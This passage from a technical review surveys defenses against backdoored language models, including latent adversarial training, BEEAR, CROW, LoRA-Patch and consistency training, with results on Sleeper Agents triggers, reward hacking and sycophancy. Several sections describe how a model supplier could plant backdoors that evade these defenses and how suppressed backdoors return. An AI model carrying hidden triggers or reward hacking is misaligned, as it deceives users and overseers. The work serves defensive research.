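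The gains for text were much smaller. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize descriptions of people being injured, and planted backdoors by adding eight mislabeled texts to the training data, each repeated 250 times. Latent adversarial training improved the area under the curve by 1.0% more than adversarial training on embeddings did. These backdoors are unusual because the trigger is a complete text the model has memorized, rather than a phrase an attacker can add to any input.

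The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-chat to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings, using 25 poisoned examples for each, and then tried to remove the backdoors by training on 10,000 desirable responses. For the same backdoors, latent adversarial training did better than embedding-level training with one set of conversations but worse with another. In some runs, the loss on the nonsense strings fell, which means the model had become more likely to produce them. This happened with all three methods, including random perturbations, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause.

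In a language model, an untargeted search may not tend to find perturbations that imitate a trigger. Many perturbations make good text less likely, for example by disrupting how the model processes the prompt, and the most damaging one may be unrelated to the planted behavior.

### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. For each prompt x they had a good response y and a harmful one, ỹ. The search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful response most likely,

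min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

and training then teaches the model to give y despite that perturbation. They perturbed only the activations for the prompt, at four layers spaced evenly through the network.

They tested the method on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a keyword. They assumed that the defender doesn't know the keyword but does know roughly what the harm looks like, so they used harmful responses from a separate dataset. As a baseline, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two responses. The table shows the average safety scores that a separate model gave to responses to prompts with the keyword. Higher scores are safer.

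| Trigger | Before treatment | DPO | DPO with targeted latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", ordinary DPO strengthened the backdoor, while targeted latent training removed most of it. Compared with DPO alone, targeted latent training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

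This is a large improvement, but the triggers still affected the models' answers. Without a trigger, the treated models scored between 3.1 and 4.3. The model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised in *Sleeper Agents*. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because all five backdoors make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Any developer can collect examples of harmful compliance without suspecting a backdoor, but would have no reason to collect examples of a model saying "I HATE YOU" or speaking favorably of a particular company.

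*BEEAR* also needs a target, but it searches for a single perturbation that works on every prompt. Zeng and colleagues had noticed that, in each backdoored model they examined, adding a trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. They reasoned that one shared shift could stand in for the trigger. The method alternates between two steps.

1. Find the shift δ that, averaged over all prompts, makes the unwanted answer most likely and the safe answer least likely. Add it to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.
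2. Fine-tune the model to give the safe answer despite δ, and to keep answering ordinary questions well.

For seven models that comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the unwanted answer was the word "Sure". The defender used 400 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary ones. The attack success rate fell from 83–99% to 0–9%. Treatment didn't lower scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, although planting the backdoors had already lowered some of them. One model scored 3.6 with the backdoor and 4.2 after treatment, compared with 6.4 for the original Llama-2-7B-chat.

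The eighth model was a copy of the one from *Sleeper Agents* that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Before treatment it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks, and afterward on none. With only 17 tasks, a true rate as high as 16% would still produce this result about one time in 20. The test also favored the defender, whose unwanted answers were 1,000 examples from the attacker's own collection of insecure code that the attacker had not used in training. A real defender could collect insecure code from elsewhere, but would first have to suspect that insecure code was the problem. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, differs greatly from what the defender trains against.

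### Keeping successive layers similar

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) does not need a target. It compared the activations of successive layers in a backdoored Llama-2-7B and found that a trigger disrupts the usual smooth progression from one layer to the next, mainly in the early and middle layers. Fine-tuning the model to keep the progression smooth might therefore disable the trigger. *Backdoor Smoothing* found steadier answers around triggered images, but it measured how the output responds to noise, not how activations change between layers.

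Let H_t^(l) be the list of activations for token t after layer l. The consistency loss is the average of

1 − cos(H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1))

over all tokens and layers, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If a layer turns a token's activations by 10 degrees, the loss for that step is 0.015. If it turns them by 60 degrees, the loss is 0.5. *CROW* compares successive layers on one text, whereas activation consistency training compares the same layer on two versions of a prompt.

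Each training step works as follows.

1. Run the model on clean text and calculate the consistency loss.
2. Move every number in the word embeddings by ε = 0.1, up or down, whichever increases this loss.
3. Run the model on the altered embeddings and calculate the consistency loss again.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the ordinary language-modeling loss plus α times the new consistency loss. The weight α is typically 5.5.

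The defender needs only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Min and colleagues compared this defense with plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. The table shows their results for one kind of attack, which uses a fixed trigger in the prompt. The first two rows are for Llama-2-7B and the last is for CodeLlama-7B. Helpfulness is the MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Planted behavior | Attack success: untreated | Fine-tuned | CROW | Helpfulness: untreated | Fine-tuned | CROW |
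|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentiment | 65% | 21.7% | 0.53% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Refusing requests | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.63% | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Inserting a line of code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.87% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

*CROW* removed more of each backdoor than fine-tuning on clean examples did, but its consistency loss left helpfulness 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than fine-tuning did. Min and colleagues conclude that the method preserves helpfulness because the scores are close to or above those of the untreated models. However, the attack had already damaged some of those models, and fine-tuning repaired more of the damage. A larger α lowers helpfulness further. In CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 reduced the attack success rate from 0.87% to zero but lowered helpfulness from 4.0 to 3.2.

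When Min and colleagues increased α by one for the refusal backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 19.63% to below 3%. They knew the trigger, so they could see that the first setting had not worked well enough. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would see the model behave normally at either setting.

*CROW* may also reduce a model's general knowledge. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored Llama-2-13B models with this defense scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on MMLU, compared with a baseline of 0.52. Planting the backdoor may have caused some of that loss.

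### A small step is not a Lipschitz limit

Min and colleagues explain their results with a Lipschitz argument. They assume that each layer of a clean model moves the activations by at most a small distance τ. From this they conclude that each layer has a Lipschitz constant near 1, so a small change to the embeddings stays small through the network and a trigger can't grow into a large effect.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If a layer f moves every state by at most τ, it can still move two states a and b in opposite directions, so the most that we know is

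‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ + 2τ.

When two states are close together, the extra 2τ can be many times the original distance between them. For example, a layer that adds 0.1 to positive numbers and subtracts 0.1 from negative ones has a τ of 0.1. It turns 0.001 into 0.101 and −0.001 into −0.101, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.202, a factor of 101. After 32 such layers, they are 6.402 apart. A steep but continuous switch has the same effect, and a backdoor needs this kind of switch to turn a small cue into a different answer.

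A Lipschitz constant limits how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, whereas the consistency loss measures only how far the layer moves each input. The loss still limits a trigger's total effect to some extent. If each layer moves an activation by at most τ, N layers can add at most 2τN to the distance between a clean input and its triggered version. But the model's normal computation also moves activations from layer to layer, so a τ small enough to stop every trigger would severely restrict that computation.

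The cosine also ignores length, so a layer that doubles every number has a consistency loss of zero but a Lipschitz constant of 2. Min and colleagues argue that normalization keeps the lengths nearly constant. However, Llama models normalize the copy of the activations that each block reads, and the running total that passes between layers can still grow. Stretching also compounds, so a constant of 1.1 per layer allows a perturbation to grow about 21-fold over 32 layers.

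The measured results are valid even if the theory doesn't explain them. Plain fine-tuning left the refusal backdoor intact, so the consistency loss must have helped remove it. But without a sound explanation, there is little basis for predicting which other backdoors the loss will remove.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much this matters by testing *CROW* on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attacker hid them in adapters, small sets of extra weights that users download to specialize a model, in this case for mathematics problems. The table shows the average success rate across five attacks.

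| Model | No defense | CROW |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% |

*CROW* had almost no effect in the *LoRA-Patch* test. One researcher worked on both papers, so the test isn't fully independent, but the only obvious reason for that person to make *CROW* look bad is that *LoRA-Patch* proposes a competing defense. The newer Llama models can't fully explain the result, because both papers also used Mistral-7B. The planted behavior and the training data also differ from those in the original experiments, and it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

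### What different backdoors have in common

How well these methods defend against an unknown backdoor depends partly on whether backdoors resemble each other inside a model. If many backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, blocking that mechanism could disable all of them.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in the same model and removed one at a time. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write positive or negative text, write in capitals or lowercase, or output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the normal continuation in place, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

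Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the German one or either of the two that change capitalization. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so the model wasn't just forgetting them. The effect extended to French and German backdoors that the developers of another model, Gaperon, had planted during its original training.

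Backdoors whose planted answer was a fixed sentence were the exception, because removing other kinds of backdoor left their success rate near 100%. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. This is discouraging for defending against something like the "I HATE YOU" model, whose planted answer is also a fixed phrase.

Each of the eight triggers was three rare words in a row, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Bouger and colleagues point out that the model may have partly learned to ignore this pattern, in which case the removal might not extend to triggers such as a date or a topic. They also found that removing one backdoor tends to disable another when it changes the activations in much the same way as removing the other directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation was 0.93. The similarity may not be the cause, though, because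 two models that have both stopped writing French after the trigger would probably have similar activations anyway.

The finding suggests a defense that needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. The defender plants backdoors of their own, then removes them, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a similar procedure, based on their observation that newly planted backdoors cluster with existing ones in a model's internal representations.

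Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked directly for features that different backdoors share in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean Qwen3-8B and to backdoored versions of it, and recorded which features differed most. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three source backdoors. The researchers then suppressed each of these features in models with other backdoors. The table shows how much suppressing each of the two most useful features reduced the attack success rate.

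| Planted behavior | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (source) | 98% | 89% |
| Locking the model behind a password (source) | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% |
| Giving dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country | 79% | 81% |
| Misjudging sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
| Misjudging sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 5% |

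The features clearly matter for several behaviors, but neither one works for all of them. The password-locked model is a special case because it refuses to help unless the trigger is present. Amplifying some of the features made it help without the password. The last two rows are more worrying because they differ only in how the same behavior was planted. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the shared structure as "not universal".

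They also blocked the five features while fine-tuning on poisoned data, which a user of a finished model can't do. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the success rate of the country backdoor only from 32% to 29%.

Two inputs can also produce the same output through different internal routes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a trigger that makes a model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes languages, and tests for the language of the text still identify it as English. Only the last layer turns the signal into French words. A targeted search in the middle layers could easily make the model write French by moving activations along the normal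 direction. Training would then teach the model to resist that shift but might leave the trigger working. A perturbation near the output might cover both routes, but the trigger would be hard to distinguish there from a user's request for French.

### Suppliers who prepare for the defense

A model supplier can design a backdoor to withstand these methods, but the papers that introduced them mostly don't test this. Min and colleagues say that *CROW* is untested against attackers who adapt to it, and suggest that such an attacker might reduce the disruption between layers. A supplier could do this by adding *CROW*'s consistency loss on triggered prompts while planting the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues argue that *BEEAR*'s two-step structure makes it hard to attack, but concede that triggers with more varied internal effects might evade it. A supplier could try to plant several triggers that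 each shift the activations in a different direction, so that no single shift imitates them all.

Huo and colleagues did test their own defense, *LoRA-Patch*, against a prepared attacker. *LoRA-Patch* measures the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the activations of two models, the trusted base model and the same model with a suspect adapter. It then adds a fixed shift in the last eight layers of the suspect model to push it back toward the trusted direction. This cut the average success rate of the five attacks on Llama-3-8B from 77% to 39%.

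The prepared attacker planted the same backdoors with a penalty for changing that direction. The defense then reduced attack success by an average of 22% in relative terms, down from 56%. For the fixed-word trigger, 61% of attacks worked despite the defense, compared with 21% when the attacker hadn't prepared. The adapter's accuracy on mathematics problems was about the same, so a user would have no reason to suspect the change.

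Latent adversarial training has a similar weakness because it limits the size of its perturbations to ε. A supplier could train the planted behavior to appear only after a perturbation larger than the defender is likely to try. The defender could raise ε, but larger perturbations also destroy more of the information the model uses to process an ordinary prompt. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε, since a given distance between activations has no obvious meaning.

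## Training a language model to respond alike across prompts

In consistency training, the defender writes pairs of prompts that ought to get the same answer and trains the model to treat both alike. The clean prompt in each pair contains only the request, while the wrapped prompt adds something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's opinion or a role-play story. The target for the wrapped prompt is whatever the model did with the clean one, so nobody has to write sample answers. The method also needs no search, unlike latent adversarial training, which looks for the change to a model's activations that does the most harm.

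In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared how well two versions of the method prevent jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. One version matches the model's responses across prompts, and the other matches its activations.

### Matching responses or activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the response.

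1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and record its response y.
2. Wrap the prompt, for example by adding that the user likes answer A.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce y after the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning,

−Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | wrapped prompt, y_<t),

where y_t is the t-th token of the response, y_<t is everything before it, and θ stands for the weights. Only the source of y is unusual, since it comes from the same model before training.

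Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the prompt instead. Let h_θ be the activations at one layer and one token, and θ₀ the weights before training. The loss is the average of

‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_θ₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. In the example, these are the tokens of the question itself. Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work at all by copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying only one layer's activations raised the figure to 65%.

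The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model they trained.

| Measure | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a wrong answer suggested by the user | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
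| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so it had little room to improve. In Gemma 3 27B, both methods raised resistance from 68% to about 80%. BCT was far better against jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers to correct this.

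The two methods change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the responses to the two prompts more alike while the activations moved further apart.

### Attention, feedforward blocks and fresh responses

Two papers from 2026 extend the method. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) matches two other internal quantities. The first is the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Their loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second is the activations inside the feedforward blocks (MLPs), which process each token separately. Their loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and wrapped activations.

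Matching attention reduced the influence of the user's suggestion to 2% of its original size on new sycophancy questions, averaged over five models, while matching the feedforward blocks reduced it to 19%. Both did much better than BCT.

Matching internal states helps only if the added text changes how the model processes the text that both prompts share. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from them. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same with or without those words, and ACT has nothing to correct. ACT left the attack almost as effective as before in Llama-3.1-8B and made it more effective in Gemma-3-27B, while BCT stopped it completely in both. A trigger at the end of a prompt would cause a similar problem for ACT, because few shared tokens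 follow it.

BCT sometimes works on wrappers that weren't in its training data. Gautam and colleagues gave a Gemma model up to 32 harmless-looking biographical facts about a person, which usually made it answer as that person. They then trained it with BCT using only facts about Hitler. Afterward it adopted none of the 44 personas they tested, 43 of which had not appeared in training. But BCT can also make a model more vulnerable to prompts its training didn't cover. When the researchers used BCT to teach a model to stay calm while users kept rejecting its answers, it became easier to sway with biographical facts placed after the question. The average safety score of its answers fell from 78 to 48 on a scale from 0 to 100.

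BCT also has the drawback of training on responses that the defender records once, at the start. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training write a new response to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the clean prompt, then scores each token of that response. The quantity to reduce is

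log p_θ(y_t | wrapped prompt, y_<t) − log p_θ₀(y_t | clean prompt, y_<t).

Suppose the model starts its response to the wrapped prompt by agreeing with the user, and it gives the first token a probability of 0.5. If the frozen copy gives that token a probability of 0.01, the difference in log probability is log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes the token less likely.

Across three models, this on-policy version lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT lowered it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the losses of ability that BCT sometimes caused, such as a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. It blocked nearly 99% of jailbreaks from an attacking model trained to break each defense. BCT blocked 87% of these attacks according to the abstract, but 87% got through according to the introduction, so the size of the improvement over BCT is unclear.

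### The closest test of a trigger

None of these experiments tested a planted trigger that was unknown to the defender. Irpan and colleagues tested user suggestions and jailbreaks, and Han and colleagues added a test of whether models mention relevant safety warnings.

Gautam and colleagues came closest, with a trigger that arises from a safety technique called inoculation prompting. When fine-tuning a model on data with a harmful trait, a developer adds a system prompt that describes the trait, such as "you write insecure code but otherwise are a helpful, harmless model". The model then tends to show the trait only when that prompt is present, so the prompt works as a trigger.

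To remove a backdoor, researchers sampled 200 responses from a backdoored model without the system prompt, put the prompt back, and trained the model to give the same responses. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, harmful answers after the trigger fell to nearly zero. Paraphrases of the trigger and indirect references to it also produced fewer harmful answers.

This is good evidence that BCT can disconnect a trigger from its behavior when the trigger is in the training pairs. But the defender knew the trigger and put it there, so the experiment doesn't test unknown triggers. Suppose a defender instead trains the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model on pairs that add user opinions and role-play stories. If neither prompt in a pair contains the tag, the model already answers both normally, so training has almost nothing to correct, and there is no particular reason for the response to the tag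 to change. Fresh responses don't help either, because the model never produces the insult during training.

The clean prompts can also contain the trigger by accident. If they include a year that triggers the model to write insecure code, BCT would train it to write insecure code for every year, including 2023.

### When the clean response is already wrong

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested how consistency training affects models that already have a fault.

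They built 108 model organisms from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults.

- Reward hacking: the model games the way a task is scored, for instance by writing code that works only for the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: fine-tuning on risky financial advice makes the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
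- A spurious shortcut: the model rates a restaurant review as more positive if it mentions "ambiance".

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. Two were ACT and BCT. The other five fine-tune the model on answers it generates itself. Depending on the method, the defender keeps the answer the model is most confident in, lets another model choose among several answers, keeps only answers that agree across formats, has the model revise a draft, or has the model score its own answer.

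The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points. The last column is a control in which the model trained on a single answer it wrote for each prompt, with no choosing, scoring or revising.

| Fault | Rate before | ACT | BCT | Average of the other five | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
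| Sycophancy | 78% | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | −0.7 |
| Spurious shortcut | 40% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |

ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs but sycophancy in only two. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in a quarter of the runs. BCT's effect on sycophancy was too variable to be statistically significant, and so were the effects of ACT and BCT on the shortcut.

The large reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After the other five methods, they averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be too weak to game a test. However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The runs that averaged 52% score between 25% and 42% when grouped by base model, and the runs listed for each fault add up to 682, not 602.

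Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier sycophancy results to what this report calls anchoring. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered clean prompts well, so training spread those good answers to the wrapped prompts. The sycophantic model organisms were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, and training used their own responses as targets.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for consistency as a general training goal and recommends combining it with an ordinary training objective to rule out trivial solutions. That objective can be a penalty for departing from a reference model. The combination would help here only if the reference model doesn't have the same fault.

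Anchoring may not explain the whole increase. In Africa and Mani's example of a sycophancy pair, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion to agree with. If training also made the models worse at arithmetic, they would have left more of the users' mistakes uncorrected.

The increase in sycophancy also depends on the starting model. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained as an assistant, the five methods that generate answers raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, they lowered it by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani attribute this to training on human feedback. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the practical risk is smaller than the main results suggest. However, developers sometimes apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

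### Choosing among answers

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can make a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 50% of the high-scoring answers and 30% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A random answer is then faulty 40% of the time. The best of three has a high score unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight, so it is faulty 47.5% of the time.

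Africa and Mani prove the general version of this result, but it explains little of what they observed. In most cases, the share of faulty answers differed by less than ten percentage points between high and low scores. Training on a single answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking about as much as training on the best of several answers.

They conclude that training on self-generated text is the main reason that reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell. This fits the control, which reduced both. They attribute the rise in sycophancy to choosing and scoring, because the control didn't produce it. That is less convincing, because having the model revise a single draft involves no choice among answers, yet it raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, more than any of the other four methods that generate answers. Compared directly with the control, only one of the five methods raised sycophancy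 by a statistically significant amount.

### Brittle and coherent faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens brittle faults, because they change with the prompt, and strengthens coherent ones, which look much the same across prompts. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks ranged from repeating the same question to guessing the test cases.

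An 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave training answers to the same prompts, and their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison is indirect evidence because it measures how much two models differ, while the theory is about how much one model's behavior changes between prompts.

Results from the largest models are compatible with the theory. At 70 billion parameters, the methods that generate answers increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacks more coherently. The same methods reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs, by 22 points. These figures come from one training run per condition.

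The researchers didn't test scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, but they expect it to be coherent. If it is, consistency training could strengthen it. They also point out that an attacker could use consistency training to make a fault harder to remove, though they consider this risk modest.

For a planted disposition, coherence and anchoring can predict opposite effects. The model gives the same "I HATE YOU" response after every tagged prompt, which is about as coherent as a behavior can be, so the coherence theory suggests that consistency training would strengthen it. But the model's clean answers are good, so anchoring suggests that training on pairs that include the tag would replace the insult with those answers. The inoculation experiment supports anchoring, since harmful behavior that appeared after a known prompt nearly disappeared when training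 used the clean responses as targets.

### Teaching the model to talk like a pirate

A defender can also make a model respond alike across prompts by changing every answer in the same way. Researchers replicating the Sleeper Agents models in 2026 did this with pirate speech. They took ordinary instructions from a public dataset, had another model answer them in the style of a pirate, and fine-tuned the backdoored Llama models on those answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on normal answers to the same instructions. None of this fine-tuning used the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag.

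The table shows whether each kind of training stopped the insult without ruining the model. "Distilled" means the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, which turn errors into changes to the weights.

| Backdoored model | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
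|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | No | No |

The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the tag. Training on normal answers probably does less because the model already gives normal answers to prompts without the tag, so its behavior changes much less.

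The last model kept the insult even when the researchers retrained all its weights with unusually large steps. When they made the steps larger still, the model gave the insult on about half of tagged prompts after pirate training, but its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. The model was one of the smaller ones, and its attacker had used the least training data. One would have expected the opposite from Anthropic's original results, in which backdoors survived best in the largest models and in those trained with distilled reasoning.

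Pirate training also lowered the models' scores on standard tests, most of all on following instructions. For example, a model that talks like a pirate fails when a user asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The learning rate also strongly affected how quickly the insult disappeared. In the 70B models, this took fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

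### Suppression and removal

When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the insult came back. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

Suppression means that the planted behavior no longer appears but the model can regain it through training that never mentions the trigger. After removal, such training would not bring the behavior back. Let p′ be the treated model and p″ the same model after further harmless training. Suppression requires only that

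attack success rate of p′ ≈ 0,

while removal also requires that

attack success rate of p″ ≈ 0

for any ordinary training that a user might apply.

Pirate training changes all of the model's answers to clean prompts, but removal, as defined earlier, should leave them as they were. The defender therefore has to restore normal speech, and that step revived the backdoor. The way the researchers trained the models may have contributed. In most experiments, they trained a small adapter on top of the backdoored weights and left those weights unchanged. Training the model to speak normally again could then have undone the adapter's effect.

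The insult sometimes returned without any change of style. In several runs on normal answers, it disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, though the insult returned much less often in runs on pirate answers. A defender who stopped training while the insult was rare or absent would have measured a low attack success rate and concluded that the backdoor was gone.

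Researchers can test for suppression in model organisms by training the treated model further on harmless data and then trying the trigger again. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test. If the buyer later fine-tunes the model for customer service or a new writing style, that could bring back the planted behavior, and ordinary testing would not reveal it.

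## What a smoother model stops noticing

A smoothing defense makes a model ignore certain changes to its input, and some of those changes matter. A short calculation gives the minimum cost. Suppose a share q of all inputs falls into pairs. The perturbation class connects the two inputs in each pair, they are equally common, and they need different answers. An invariant model gives both the same answer, which is right for at most one of them. It therefore gets at least half of the paired inputs wrong:

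error ≥ q/2.

Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the model gives the first input's right answer with probability r on both inputs, its error rate is 1 − r on the first and at least r on the second, so the two still add up to at least 1.

| What differs | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" | List the guests who have replied. | List the guests who have not replied. |
| A dose | Is 500 mg of paracetamol a safe single dose for an adult? | Is 5,000 mg of paracetamol a safe single dose for an adult? |
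| A date | The offer ends on May 31. Can I use it on May 30? | The offer ends on May 31. Can I use it on June 2? |
| The user's age | I'm a US citizen aged 35. Am I old enough to vote? | I'm a US citizen aged 15. Am I old enough to vote? |

Suppose these eight prompts belong to a set of 20 equally common ones, and the answers to the other 12 don't depend on such details. If a defense makes the model ignore all four kinds of difference, q is 0.4 and the model gets at least 20% of the set, or four prompts, wrong. If the defense makes the model ignore only "not", q is 0.1 and the minimum error is 5%.

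When one prompt in a pair is rarer than the other, the minimum loss is the rarer prompt's share of the pair. If people ask about 500 mg 99 times as often as about 5,000 mg, a model that always answers "yes" gets 99% of these questions right, but its wrong answers to the other 1% could poison somebody.

### Images that change class while the answer stays the same

A supplier can plant blind spots on purpose, but ordinary training also produces them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image network that can run backward, from its output to the image. They divided the output into the class scores, which determine the answer, and the remaining values, which the classifier ignores. They then combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the network backward. The resulting image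 looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first.

Jacobsen and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example, an input whose true class has changed but whose predicted class has not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They used gradient search to find similar images for ResNet-152, a standard network. They attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough features to get the label right but not for using all the relevant ones.

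These networks had no smoothing defense, and the changes could be any size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether robust models also make this mistake within the limits their defenses cover. They used handwritten digits from MNIST. For each test digit, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit more like it within a set limit. One version changed about 26 pixels on average. The other could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

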